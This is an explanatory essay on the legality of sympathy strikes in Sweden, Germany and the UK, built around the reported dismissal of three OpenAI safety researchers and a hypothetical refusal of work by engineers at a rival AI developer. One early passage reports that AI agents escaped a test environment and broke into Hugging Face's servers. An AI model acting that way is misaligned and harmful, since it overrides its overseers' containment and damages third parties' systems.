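# Refusing to build an AI product in support of staff dismissed by another developer: the law in Germany, Sweden and the UK

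## The dismissals at OpenAI, the test case and the terms

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the news on 1 October (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 8 October the three published a letter defending their actions. OpenAI replied the next day that they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

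If engineers at a rival company had then refused to work until OpenAI took the three back, labour lawyers would have called it sympathy action. This is industrial action (a strike or other collective withholding of work) against one's own employer in support of workers in dispute with a different employer. Swedish law allows much of it, while British law protects almost none of it. German courts apply a proportionality test to each case, asking whether the action suits its aim, whether something milder would have been enough, and whether the harm is excessive.

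### What each side says about the dismissals

All three worked close to OpenAI's most sensitive safety problems. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Balesni worked on the same investigation. He was also trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models "monitorable", which roughly means that people can still read a model's written reasoning and catch it misbehaving. Wang co-led the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

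OpenAI has kept its accusation general. It first said that the three employees had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later alleged to *Fortune* a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not describe any of them. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI also said that the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

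The three say they were given more specific reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the reason she was given concerned an executive's email account.

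Korbak, Wang and Balesni address these points in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They argue that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak followed the policies as they stood at the time. They say Balesni discussed his cross-company work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They also say Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three deny leaking a story to *The Information*, a technology news site, about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor.

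OpenAI responded on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). But Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Wang herself says she opened the email, and nobody doubts that Korbak talked to METR, since that was his job. The two sides disagree about what the rules allowed at the time and about OpenAI's motive. Outsiders cannot settle either point from what they have published. OpenAI still had not disclosed its specific reasons when it answered the letter.

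The two sides are closer about the future than one would expect. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to spell out how staff may work with external safety organisations. They do not ask for their jobs back. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo, which OpenAI gave to NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations.

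### Open letters, and no refusal of work

Wang warned on social media that more dismissals could follow unless employees, apparently meaning OpenAI's own, took a stand. AI researchers are better placed to do that than most employees. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that the most sought-after researchers are offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that talent is so scarce that executives have to listen. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff also say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Curi interprets the October dismissals as a sign that OpenAI's tolerance for dissent has limits.

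Staff acting across companies have so far written letters. In the best known, the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the count had passed 1,200 a day after publication. Korbak and colleagues counted 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI. Wang coined the term "pacing".

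The statement came before the dismissals and is very different from a strike. The signatories demand nothing of their employers and do not threaten to stop work. Employees also do not usually plan industrial action with their own chief executive, and the signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as well as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

An earlier letter was slightly closer to sympathy action. In February 2026, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed in support of the limits that their competitor Anthropic wanted on military uses of AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). These staff took a side in a dispute outside their own companies, hoping that their employers would adopt similar limits. But they were supporting a company in a conflict with the government, and they too kept working.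 It is doubtful whether letters achieve much. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* describes one that asked Google's chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified work but did not stop the deals that followed.

As of early December 2026, there is no public report of staff at one AI developer refusing work in support of staff at another. In Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, invited the interviewer to imagine a strike by the people behind Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, but said she was not claiming one was close. Fortune (2026) reports that the union campaign at DeepMind includes plans for "research strikes", in which staff would not work on core products such as Gemini. Those strikes, however, would be over Google's own conduct.

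### The test case

With no real refusal to examine, an invented one has to serve.

Developer A has dismissed three safety researchers, in circumstances as contested as those at OpenAI. Developer B has 400 engineers. For ten working days, forty of them refuse to work on one named agent product and demand that A reinstate the researchers. They come to work every day and offer to do any other work. A and B are rivals with no shared owner or supply contract. B's engineers work in London, Stockholm or Berlin, and whether they may do this depends on the law of the place where they work.

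The demand for reinstatement goes further than anything in the real letter. The test case includes it because colleagues would obviously ask for it, and because it shows the main oddity of sympathy action, which is that the employer under pressure cannot grant the demand. B did not dismiss anyone and cannot rehire A's staff. The engineers could argue that B was helping A to hold out if B supplied A or had taken over work that A could no longer do, but in the test case B does neither. The refusal may even help A, which competes with B and would benefit from a delay to B's product.

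The refusal would probably put pressure on A through reputation and recruitment. A recruits from the same small pool of researchers as B, and A's staff and future hires would learn something from a public refusal by forty of them about how their profession regards the dismissals. B's managers might also raise the matter with A's managers, if only to get work on B's product restarted. Neither effect is certain, and a court that looks for a link between the pressure and the aim may find this one weak.

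The small scale of the refusal favours the engineers. Forty people over ten days is 400 of B's 4,000 working days, and B does not lose all of those because the forty are available for other tasks. The disruption to B also depends on factors such as how many of the product's key people are among the forty and whether the ten days fall just before a launch.

The test case leaves open whether a trade union has called the refusal and whether B has signed an agreement with a union, because the legal answer depends on both facts. An AI developer may well have no union. Steinhorn cites official US figures showing union membership of 3.7% in computer and mathematical occupations, compared with 10% elsewhere. Swedish engineers are much more likely to be union members.

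### Strikes, agreements and kinds of dispute

In a strike, workers jointly stop all work to put pressure on an employer. The forty engineers' refusal is only partial, since they withhold one part of the job and offer the rest, like dockers who will unload every ship in the harbour except one. The engineers can fairly call this milder than a strike, but B can fairly answer that it hired them to do the work it assigns, and that they want to choose among their tasks on full pay, while strikers give up their pay.

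A collective agreement between a union and an employer, or an association of employers, fixes pay and other conditions for a group of workers. In Sweden and Germany it is legally binding and carries a peace obligation, which bars the union from taking industrial action over matters the agreement settles while it is in force. Employers accept the agreement partly to get this peace. British law normally presumes that a collective agreement is not a legally binding contract, so a peace obligation seldom arises there. In the test case, B's engineers want nothing from B that a collective agreement would regulate, and it is not obvious whether a peace obligation at B also covers a dispute at A.

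The main dispute is the one that the sympathy action supports, here the dispute between A and the three researchers. Its legal character can matter a great deal, because a court may refuse to protect sympathy action if the main dispute would itself be an improper ground for a strike.

Labour lawyers distinguish rights disputes from interests disputes. A rights dispute is about what existing law or an existing contract requires, and courts decide it. An interests dispute is about what future terms should be. Courts cannot decide it because there is no rule yet to apply, so the parties bargain and may take industrial action if that fails. A dispute over whether a dismissal was lawful is a standard example of a rights dispute.

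The OpenAI affair involves both kinds of dispute. Whether Korbak broke the policies on outside contacts as they stood in the summer of 2026 is a question of rights. The letter's request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations concerns future rules, so a union that took it up would have an interests dispute. A demand for reinstatement is harder to classify. It may rest on the claim that the dismissals were unlawful, or the workers may want reinstatement whether or not they were lawful. The engineers at B have not said which they mean.

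### Three meanings of "protected"

When someone asks whether the law protects the forty engineers, the question could be any of these:

- Can B sue the union, or whoever else organised the refusal? B might claim damages for its losses. It might also ask for an injunction, a court order to call the action off. For a refusal of ten days the injunction is the bigger threat, because an order on the third day ends the matter, while a claim for damages can take years.
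- Can B dismiss an engineer for taking part? Even a "no" comes in different strengths. In some systems the engineer keeps the job, and in others the engineer mostly gets compensation for losing it.
- Does an engineer who refuses the work break the employment contract? If so, B may have grounds for a warning or some other sanction, even if it cannot go as far as dismissal.

A "legal" strike means something different in Britain than in Germany or Sweden. When a British union calls a lawful strike against its members' own employer, the employer cannot sue the union for it, and a striker dismissed for taking part can claim unfair dismissal. But the striker has normally still broken the contract. In Germany and Sweden, a lawful strike suspends the duty to work, so taking part is not a breach.

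None of the three meanings includes pay. In all three countries an employer normally owes no wages for time spent on strike, even if the strike is lawful. The forty engineers should not count on being paid either, even though they are at their desks and willing to do other work. A British employer that makes clear it will not accept only part of the job can usually withhold the whole day's pay, even from someone who spent the day on other tasks. Each engineer would then lose two weeks' salary, though a union, if there is one, may replace part of it from its strike fund. Most people on an AI engineer's salary could absorb that loss. Dismissal would cost them far more, especially if they hold unvested company shares.

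## The case for protection, and Swedish law

In July 2025 Lord Hendy, a Labour peer and employment barrister, asked the House of Lords to make sympathy action lawful again in Britain. "Solidarity between workers is not confined to the happenstance of employer identity," he said (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill Debate*). He thought this mattered even more now that businesses have split into so many separate employers. A month earlier he had given a more basic reason for protecting strikes of any kind, which was that workers who cannot withdraw their labour together have no leverage against an employer's much greater power (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill Debate*, 2025).

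His example was P&O Ferries, which dismissed about 800 seafarers on the spot and replaced them with agency crews. According to Hendy, the company broke the law on purpose, because it knew exactly how much compensation it would owe and was willing to pay. The seafarers could not strike, since they no longer had jobs. Workers at Dover and the other Channel ports could have stopped work in support, but the unions could not call on them to do so.

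Like the seafarers, the three researchers in the test case have been dismissed, so only other workers can put pressure on A by withholding labour. Hendy's point about compensation also applies. Given what AI companies pay researchers, the sum a court might award three people for unfair dismissal is unlikely to deter A.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. P&O replaced its crews, but A still has nearly all its staff, who could themselves strike over the dismissals (though they may well be afraid to, having seen what happened to the three). Port workers at Dover could have disrupted P&O's sailings directly, whereas B's engineers do nothing that A needs. And by Hendy's account P&O knowingly broke the law, while nobody has shown that A did anything unlawful.

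Lord Jackson, a Conservative, objected to the P&O example. In Parallel Parliament's *Lord Jackson of Peterborough* (2025), he calls the company's conduct "pretty lamentable" but says it is always bad law to legislate from unique circumstances. Hendy answered that P&O was an egregious example and not the basis of his argument. Jackson is right that few employers dismiss 800 people in a day, but the test case depends on a fact common to everyone who has lost their job, which is that they have no work left to withhold.

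Hendy also argued that treaties oblige Britain to allow sympathy action. He quoted Tony Blair, who as Labour's employment spokesman in 1990 called its abolition "way out of line with anything that happens anywhere else". Sweden, for example, allows sympathy action.

### The Swedish rules, step by step

Swedish labour law leaves most regulation to unions and employers. Nyström (2025), in *Utredning av institutionella anordningar för kollektiva förhandlingar och arbetskonflikter*, traces this model to the years around 1900, when both sides set up their national organisations. They made a basic agreement in 1938, and since then the state has by custom stayed neutral in industrial conflicts. Unions may take industrial action unless a rule forbids it, so sympathy action is lawful if no prohibition applies.

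Chapter 2, article 14 of the Instrument of Government, part of Sweden's constitution, gives unions, employers and employers' associations the right to take industrial action unless a statute or an agreement provides otherwise. Hansson (2024), in *Rätten till stridsåtgärder på arbetsmarknaden*, explains that under this wording the right belongs to the union and an individual engineer has none of her own. But the union's right would be worthless if employers could dismiss members for using it, so an employer may not end someone's employment for taking part in lawful action.

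A simple majority in parliament could also abolish sympathy action, because the constitution allows ordinary statutes to limit the right. These limits do not have to meet the proportionality requirement that the constitution attaches to limits on many other rights. An early draft would have allowed limits only where national security, wartime supplies or the country's economic welfare made them necessary, but the final text has no such condition.

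So far Parliament has kept it. The prohibitions are in the Co-Determination Act of 1976, known by its Swedish initials MBL. Section 41, in the English text of Government Offices of Sweden's *Employment (Co-Determination in the Workplace) Act*, applies to employers and employees who have a collective agreement. They may not take action that their own organisation has not approved, or that breaks a peace clause in the agreement itself. They also may not take action in order to:

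- put pressure on the other side in a dispute over what the agreement means, whether it is valid, or whether someone has broken it or the act;
- change the agreement;
- bring in a term that is meant to apply once the agreement has ended;
- "aid someone else who is not permitted to implement an industrial action".

The last item makes it unlawful to help someone who may not take industrial action. Lawyers infer that it is lawful to help someone who may. Hansson confirms that this holds even where the union has an agreement with the employer and could not take action there on its own account. The legislature seems to share this reading. When it tightened the act in 2019, it exempted support for "someone else's lawful industrial action" from one of the new limits, and the government wrote in the bill, *Prop. 2018/19:105*, that the right to take sympathy action was unaffected.

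According to Hansson, a union can sign an agreement, promise peace and still stop work because the promise covers only the matters that the two sides have settled between them. Suppose B has an agreement with an engineers' union on pay and hours. A strike for higher pay during its term would be unlawful because it would be an attempt to change the agreement. Engineers who refuse to work on the agent product in support of action at A are not seeking a change in pay, hours or anything else in the agreement. Employers are not satisfied with this explanation because B loses the work in both cases.

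According to a summary from Riksdagen, the Swedish parliament, a collective agreement may contain a wider peace obligation than the act imposes. An employer can bargain for such a clause, and action that breaches it is unlawful. The union at B would need to read its own agreement first.

Protection also requires the main action to be lawful. Under section 42, a union may not organise or support unlawful industrial action, and nobody may join unlawful action that others have taken. According to Arena Idé (2024), a left-leaning think tank, the main action may be unlawful if, for example, the employer in that dispute already has a collective agreement or the union did not call the action properly and in time. B's engineers could therefore lose their protection because of a mistake at A, even if they made none themselves.

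Swedish sympathy action must support another industrial action, so the dismissed researchers' grievance is not enough. The three researchers have no labour to withhold, so somebody else must take action against A before B's engineers have anything to support. A union with members among A's remaining staff could call a strike. It might also declare an employment blockade, which asks people not to take jobs at a company. Section 41 b expressly allows such blockades even against a business with no employees, and one against A would suit an industry that competes so hard for researchers. It is doubtful whether any of this would be lawful over a dismissal, because the 2019 changes also ban action meant to exert pressure in a legal dispute. Swedish law would therefore solve more of the problem Hendy described than British law does, but not all of it.

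Finally, under section 45 the union must give at least seven working days' written notice to the other side and to the National Mediation Office, the state agency that mediates in labour disputes. B would have more than a week to rearrange its work before a refusal of ten working days began. Hansson adds that an employer facing a strike may bring in other people to do the work. B could move some of its 360 other engineers to the product if they were willing.

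### The Tesla conflict

A dispute at Tesla has recently put these rules to an unusually hard test. On 27 October 2023, about 40 mechanics walked out of ten Tesla workshops across Sweden. Their union, IF Metall, wanted a collective agreement with TM Sweden, Tesla's Swedish subsidiary. Tesla has a policy of not signing such agreements and said its staff already had terms as good as or better than those the union was asking for, as BusinessLIVE (2023) and FI Showroom reported.

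The strikers were few, and many of their colleagues kept working. According to Social Europe's *Tesla outlasted the world’s strongest union movement*, about 80 mechanics were out at the height of the strike, and roughly 40% of the union's members at Tesla never joined. Most of the pressure had to come from outside. Fourteen unions from four countries took sympathy action, and unions issued about 100 notices of industrial action in all. Among other things:

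- Dockworkers refused to unload Tesla's cars, eventually in all Nordic ports.
- Postal workers stopped deliveries to Tesla. The unions behind this were Seko and ST, which organises state employees.
- Electricians stopped work at Tesla's workshops and charging stations.
- Cleaners stayed away from its premises, and the Transport Workers' Union stopped collecting its waste, a tactic that Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, found "extremely weird".
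- Unions blocked production of a safety component for Tesla at a Swedish factory.
- IF Metall stopped technicians at Linde from servicing Tesla's trucks. Its contract secretary told Teslarati that this was no big deal for Linde, since Tesla was a small customer.

The refusals at Linde and the component factory come closest to the test case, because people went to work as usual and refused only certain tasks. But all of these workers withheld something that Tesla needed, whereas B's engineers would withhold something that only B needs. Sections 41 and 42 do not require sympathy action to affect the business of the employer in the main dispute, so this difference should not in itself make the refusal unlawful. Linde's experience is a poor guide to how much B would suffer, however, because Linde lost one small customer and B would lose time on its own product.

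At first many people expected the unions to win. One observer quoted in The Irish Times' *Elon Musk calls strikes ‘insane’ as Swedish workers take on Tesla* (2023) did not think Tesla could stay in Sweden without an agreement, recalling that unions had beaten Toys R Us in 1995. The Danish pension fund PensionDanmark sold Tesla shares worth 476 million Danish crowns, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Swedish court rules against Tesla in labour dispute* (2023).

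Tesla got round most of the blockades. It brought in workers from its workshops in at least 14 European countries. When dockers blocked the car carriers, it moved cars by lorry and passenger ferry, and it shifted production of the blocked component abroad. The Tesla Model Y was the most-registered car in Sweden in March 2026 (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Sweden's mail dispute against Postnord heads to Supreme Court*).

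The strike at Tesla ended on 19 August 2026, after 1,027 days, without a collective agreement. IF Metall announced that month that it was ending all industrial action because Tesla had paid all the union's striking members to leave and the action "can no longer have an effect". The union's statement is in IndustriALL's *IF Metall ends industrial action against Tesla after almost three years* (2026).

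This is not encouraging for engineers who hope to change another AI developer's mind. Tesla spent heavily to avoid signing an agreement that other employers accept as routine. A developer that had publicly accused three researchers of misconduct would also be reluctant to take them back, and it could probably hold out for far longer than ten days. A writer in Social Europe, who has written a book on the conflict and clearly sides with the strikers, believes that a firm with about 400 employees in Sweden, as Tesla has, would normally have started negotiating within weeks if its production and suppliers were in the country. A foreign AI developer with a small Swedish office would have much the same advantage as Tesla.

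### The number plates in court

The postal blockade led to the main court cases. New cars need number plates, and the Swedish Transport Agency sent plates only through the postal company PostNord. When postal workers stopped delivering to Tesla, its plates no longer arrived, and Tesla sued both the agency and PostNord.

In November 2023 the district court in Norrköping ordered the agency to hand over the plates to Tesla within seven days or pay a fine of about $95,000, according to FI Showroom. The order did not last, because the district court and the court of appeal later held that Tesla should have taken its complaint to an administrative court, as The Local reported. That outcome concerned jurisdiction and has little to do with sympathy action.

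The case against PostNord matters more. Tesla asked the district court in Solna to make PostNord deliver the plates using staff who were not members of Seko. In December 2023 the court refused to order this while the case was pending, and an appeals court agreed two weeks later (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Swedish court rejects Tesla appeal over licence plates*, 2023). In October 2024 the Solna court rejected the claim itself. Judge Patrik Alm said that the parties in the labour market have the right to take action and that "the state should not intervene" (Drive Tesla Canada, *Swedish labour secures court win over Tesla*). Tesla lost again in the court of appeal. According to Alvarez, both courts held that the constitution protected the action, and Tesla had to pay about 8.5 million kronor in legal costs.

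The Supreme Court agreed in May 2026 to hear the case and is not expected to hold a hearing before February or March 2027. As of early December 2026 the case was still pending, although the strike that led to it had ended.

Tesla sued PostNord, the postal company, and not the unions, so the court can rule for Tesla without finding the blockade unlawful. It might decide that PostNord has to perform its statutory duties by other means even during industrial action. Hansson, writing in 2024, regarded this as an open question but thought the wording of the constitution favoured a narrow answer, because it gives unions a right to take action but does not guarantee that the action will work. Such a ruling would weaken sympathy action in regulated services such as the post. It would make little difference to B, which presumably has no statutory duty to bring an agent product to market.

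Tesla also won two cases against IF Metall in the Labour Court, which ordered the union to pay 827,500 kronor in costs. One dispute between them in that court, Arbetsdomstolen's *AD 2026 nr 38* (2026), was about Tesla's duties to inform and negotiate with the union, not about whether other unions could support the strike.

### Whether Swedish courts apply a proportionality test

Swedish courts do not require sympathy action to be proportionate when it supports a lawful main action. The act has no such rule, and the Labour Court declined to stop a union on this ground in 1998. Kurt Kellerman, a small textile company, had refused to sign a collective agreement and faced industrial action. It argued that the action violated its freedom not to join an association, or else a general principle of proportionality. Hansson reports that it lost on both points. The court said that industrial action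 is in principle allowed except in the particular cases the act lists.

This case was about a union's own demand for an agreement, so it does not strictly decide the point for sympathy action. But it would be strange if courts read an unwritten test into the law on sympathy action alone, and the PostNord rulings suggest they would not. If the state is to stay out of a conflict, its judges can hardly weigh the harm to Tesla against what the mechanics wanted. However, the Kellerman court left open the possibility that other legislation, including the European Convention on Human Rights, could in principle add limits to those in the act.

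Swedish courts consider the size of the disruption in a related kind of case. After Russia invaded Ukraine, a union gave notice of a blockade against unloading ships with Russian links. The Labour Court found the blockade unlawful in 2022 because it was meant to last so long, and would interfere so much with the employer's right to run its business, that it no longer looked like a protest. Hansson discusses this limit in connection with international sympathy action, where a union acts against an employer not directly involved in the dispute. He understands the court to mean that a protest may have no more than an insignificant effect on the running of the business.

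That is harsher than a proportionality test in one respect, since a good cause does not seem to justify a longer stoppage. It could easily affect B's engineers, because a court may well treat their refusal as a protest if nobody has taken lawful industrial action at A. Their refusal would be much riskier than an hour's walkout, because forty people refusing to work on a named product for ten working days is hard to call insignificant.

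It would also matter if A's dispute were in California. Section 42 a relaxes the ban on supporting unlawful action when a union acts over working conditions to which the act does not directly apply. Swedish unions therefore have some freedom to help workers abroad, and they have tried to use it. In 2015 Unionen, a large union for white-collar staff, gave notice of a sympathy strike in support of a Danish union in conflict with the airline Ryanair, according to Eurofound's *Sweden debate whether solidarity action should be restricted*. But the 2022 ruling suggests that this freedom is narrow when the action seriously disrupts an employer outside the dispute.

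### Should Sweden introduce one?

Swedish employers have wanted stricter rules for years, and their main complaint is about companies in B's position. In a parliamentary motion, Markus Wiechel of the Sweden Democrats and others argue that firms with no part in a conflict can only wait and hope for it to end, since they cannot influence it. B is in that position because it cannot end the conflict by signing a collective agreement, as Tesla could have done at any time during IF Metall's strike.

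They also complain about union power. Grönbäck, in *Systemet framför allt*, a study for the free-market think tank Timbro, uses data from the National Mediation Office to argue that companies facing industrial action, or the threat of it, must choose between signing a collective agreement and closing down. Grönbäck wants Sweden to adopt a proportionality principle and abolish the statutory right to sympathy action. In response to the Tesla conflict, Timbro (2024) also proposed that Sweden abolish sympathy action and ban action aimed directly at outsiders. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, the main employers' body, already firmly opposed sympathy action in 2016, and critics at the time called it disproportionate, as Eurofound recorded. Företagarna (2026), a federation of small businesses, raised proportionality and the protection of third parties again in a report on the act.

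The same people often support both abolition and proportionality, but the proposals are very different. Abolition would end the test case at once. Under a proportionality rule, the engineers could still refuse, but a court would have to consider whether ten days and forty people were too much. A Finnish government bill, published in the state's legal database Finlex, takes this milder approach. It would require unions with a collective agreement to ensure that their members do not take disproportionate sympathy action, and would set penalties of €10,000 to €150,000 for breaches of the peace obligation.

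The unions' reply is largely about who should decide. When the European Commission proposed a proportionality rule some years ago, a critic told the left-wing paper Flamman that such a principle would be completely alien to the Swedish model and would give the courts more power (*Nytt EU-förslag hotar strejkrätten*). Britta Lejon, who led ST, made a similar point after the Solna ruling, saying in Fackförbundet ST's *Väntat avslag för Tesla* (2024) that Swedes generally handle labour conflicts through negotiation and not in court, and that the district court should never have had to deal with the matter.

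The worry is reasonable, because a union considering sympathy action under the present rules can check most of the conditions in advance, such as its own agreement, the notice period and whether the main action is lawful. It would be much less sure what a judge would later find excessive. Arena Idé adds that the wide right to take action gives Swedish workers a much better chance of decent pay and conditions than workers in Britain or the United States. Unions can also point out that they rarely use sympathy action. They submitted only five notices of it in 2016, when the employers' complaints were prominent enough for Eurofound to report on them.

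The Tesla conflict disproves the idea that every company must sign or close, since Tesla did neither. But Tesla is exceptional, and Hansson thinks the threat of action alone is probably often enough to make small companies sign, because they can hardly hold out against a large union. The employers' argument is therefore strongest for small firms and weak for companies with Tesla's resources. Leading AI developers are closer to Tesla, so if B is one of them, it can survive losing a few hundred days of work on one product, though it may still fairly object to having to.

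The government has not yet taken a side. On 3 September 2026, two weeks after the strike ended, it commissioned the National Mediation Office to analyse the conflict between IF Metall and TM Sweden (Regeringen, *Uppdrag till Medlingsinstitutet att analysera Teslakonflikten*, 2026). This is a study of one dispute, not a draft law, but anyone who wants to change the rules on sympathy action will probably use it.

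## The case for prohibition, and British law

The government rejected Lord Hendy's proposal. Lord Leong, answering for ministers in the July 2025 debate, said that industrial action should take place only in a dispute between workers and "their direct employer". His reasons, as Parallel Parliament records them, were mostly practical. If sympathy action were lawful, people with no direct stake in a dispute could take co-ordinated action over it. This would disrupt more employers and more of the public, and a dispute could spread to companies that had no part in it.

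An employer in B's position would also complain, as Swedish employers do, that it cannot grant the demand. In an ordinary strike, both sides compare the cost of another lost day with the cost of giving way, and eventually they settle. Even if B offered its engineers more pay or better safety rules, the three researchers would still be out of work.

Ordinary strikes also hurt businesses that cannot end them, though. When train drivers strike over their own pay, the station café loses customers and can do nothing to settle the dispute, yet nobody proposes banning rail strikes to protect it. The café's losses are a side effect, whereas the organisers of a refusal at B would be targeting B. Most people would probably agree that B deserves more protection than the café, but it is less clear that B deserves protection against every refusal, however small.

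The claim that the forty engineers have no stake is also debatable. They belong to a small profession, and if A dismisses safety researchers without consequence, B may feel freer to do the same. But almost every worker has a similar interest in disputes elsewhere. If that interest were enough, action could escalate in the way Leong wanted to prevent. Engineers at a third and a fourth developer could join on the same ground, then technicians at the data centres, and each new employer would have less to do with the dismissals than the last.

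His argument is weaker where the other employer is really part of the same business. Hendy told the Lords that companies often split themselves up to take advantage of the ban. If an airline puts its pilots and its baggage handlers into separate companies, the handlers can no longer lawfully strike in support of the pilots, even though the same people run both companies. Leong did not offer an exception for such cases. One would not help the forty engineers, because A and B have no common owner.

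Leong also denied that Britain was unusual, saying that Australia, Canada, Austria, France and the United States prohibit sympathy action or do not protect it. Hendy replied that this was true of the United States but not of every country on the list. He conceded that the British ban does not breach the European Convention on Human Rights, since the European Court of Human Rights had accepted it in *RMT v United Kingdom* in 2014, and his argument from treaties did not rest on the Convention.

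### How the ban works

British law bans sympathy strikes by exposing their organisers to lawsuits. No statute prohibits the strikes outright, and calling one is not a crime.

An engineer who refuses work that B has assigned to her breaks her contract. Anyone who persuades her to refuse commits the civil wrong of inducing breach of contract, and B can sue them. Without an exception to this rule, a union could hardly ever lawfully call a strike, because nearly every strike involves persuading people to break their contracts.

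Parliament therefore gave organisers an immunity, now in section 219 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*. An employer cannot sue over an act done "in contemplation or furtherance of a trade dispute" solely because it induces someone to break a contract or threatens a breach. A trade dispute is, roughly, one between workers and their own employer about matters such as pay or dismissal. The immunity also depends on following certain procedures, including balloting members and notifying the employer.

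The immunity in section 219 might cover the test case if it were not for section 224. The researchers' dispute with A is about dismissal, and a union that called on B's engineers to refuse work would be trying to further it. But under section 224(1), organisers lose the immunity if the employer's claim relies on secondary action, with an exception for lawful picketing.

Subsection (2) defines secondary action, and the 1992 Act does so without any reference to motive, scale or damage. Two conditions have to hold:

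- Someone induces a worker to break a contract of employment, interferes with its performance, or threatens to do either. A threat that the worker will break the contract also counts.
- The employer under that contract "is not the employer party to the dispute".

In the test case, a union official asks forty engineers to break their contracts with B, and the dispute is between the researchers and A, so both conditions hold. Because threats count too, B would not have to wait for the refusal to begin; an announcement that the engineers will stop work on Monday unless A reinstates the researchers would be enough. B's case would not fail if some of the forty were contractors, since the section covers anyone who contracts to do the work personally.

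The union might argue that B is a party to the dispute, for example because B's chief executive has publicly defended the dismissals, or because the whole affair is a single dispute between AI developers and their safety staff. Subsection (4) rules out both arguments. An employer does not count as party to a dispute between another employer and that employer's workers, and where several employers are in dispute with their own workers, the law treats each dispute as separate.

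So if engineers at five developers stopped work on the same day in a joint protest, a British court would ask whether each group had a dispute with its own employer. Groups that did could rely on that dispute, since section 224(5) prevents an employer from treating action in it as secondary merely because it also helps workers elsewhere. Groups that stopped work only to support the others would have no such dispute to rely on.

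The picketing exception in subsection (3) is of little use to B's engineers. It covers workers of the employer in dispute, including former workers, and certain union officials who accompany them. The three researchers could stand outside A's office and peacefully ask people not to go in. If an electrician from another firm turned back and so broke his contract with that firm, the researchers would keep their immunity. They would have no immunity for picketing outside B, and a picket outside A would not reach B's engineers, who work elsewhere.

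This mechanism depends on a breach of contract, so B's engineers can still do many things that breach none. They can sign letters, criticise A in public if their contracts allow it, and decline overtime that is truly voluntary. If B lets its staff choose their own projects, forty engineers could ask to move off the agent product, and B would struggle to show that anyone had broken a contract. But the test case assumes that B assigned the work, and on that assumption it is hard to see a way round section 224.

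### What the union risks

Under sections 10 and 12 of the 1992 Act, B can sue a union in the union's own name and enforce a judgment against its property. B would almost certainly start by asking for an interim injunction, which would last until a full trial, well beyond the end of a ten-day refusal.

Courts normally grant such orders if the claimant has an arguable case and would suffer more from waiting than the other side would from the order. In strike cases, section 221 of the 1992 Act also requires the judge to consider how likely the union is to establish its immunity at trial. That can help a union whose strike is probably lawful, but not one that has called secondary action, because section 224 depends on facts that nobody would contest, such as who employs the engineers and whom the researchers are in dispute with.

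A union that followed the usual procedure would also give B ten days' notice. That is ample time to go to court, and B could obtain an order before any engineer refused work.

The Act limits the damages a court can award against a union in one claim to £1 million, even for the largest unions. If the refusal delayed an important launch, B might lose far more than that. But the limit does not apply to fines for ignoring an injunction, which a court can enforce by seizing the union's assets. A union also may not use its funds to pay an individual's fine for contempt of court.

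For these reasons, a union with competent lawyers would be very unlikely to call the refusal. Brightmine's *Industrial action 3*, a guide for personnel managers, says the legislation has aimed to deter industrial action and to contain any that occurs within "the individual employment unit". The guide calls the resulting rules a "legal minefield", but for sympathy action they leave almost no lawful route.

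If local representatives called the refusal without asking headquarters, the union could protect itself by formally disowning it, but this would leave the engineers worse off. According to the Local Government Association's *Law and trade disputes*, the action becomes unofficial at the end of the next working day, and anyone who continues after that loses the right to claim unfair dismissal.

### What the engineers risk

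Under section 236 of the 1992 Act, no court can order an engineer to go back to work on the agent product. An injunction would therefore bind the union and any other organisers, while the forty could in theory carry on refusing. They would be in breach of contract, and B could discipline them or even sue them for its losses, although employers rarely sue individual strikers.

Dismissal is the serious danger, but employees who take protected industrial action are now in a fairly strong position. According to A&O Shearman's *UK industrial action reform*, it has been automatically unfair since 18 February 2026 to dismiss them for taking that action, however long it lasts. Previously, the protection normally ended after twelve weeks. Employees need no minimum length of service to qualify.

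But under section 238A of the 1992 Act, an employee's action is "protected" only if the person who called on her to take it has immunity under section 219. When section 224 removes the union's immunity, allowing B to sue it, the engineer also loses her protection against dismissal, even if she voted in a proper ballot and behaved impeccably throughout.

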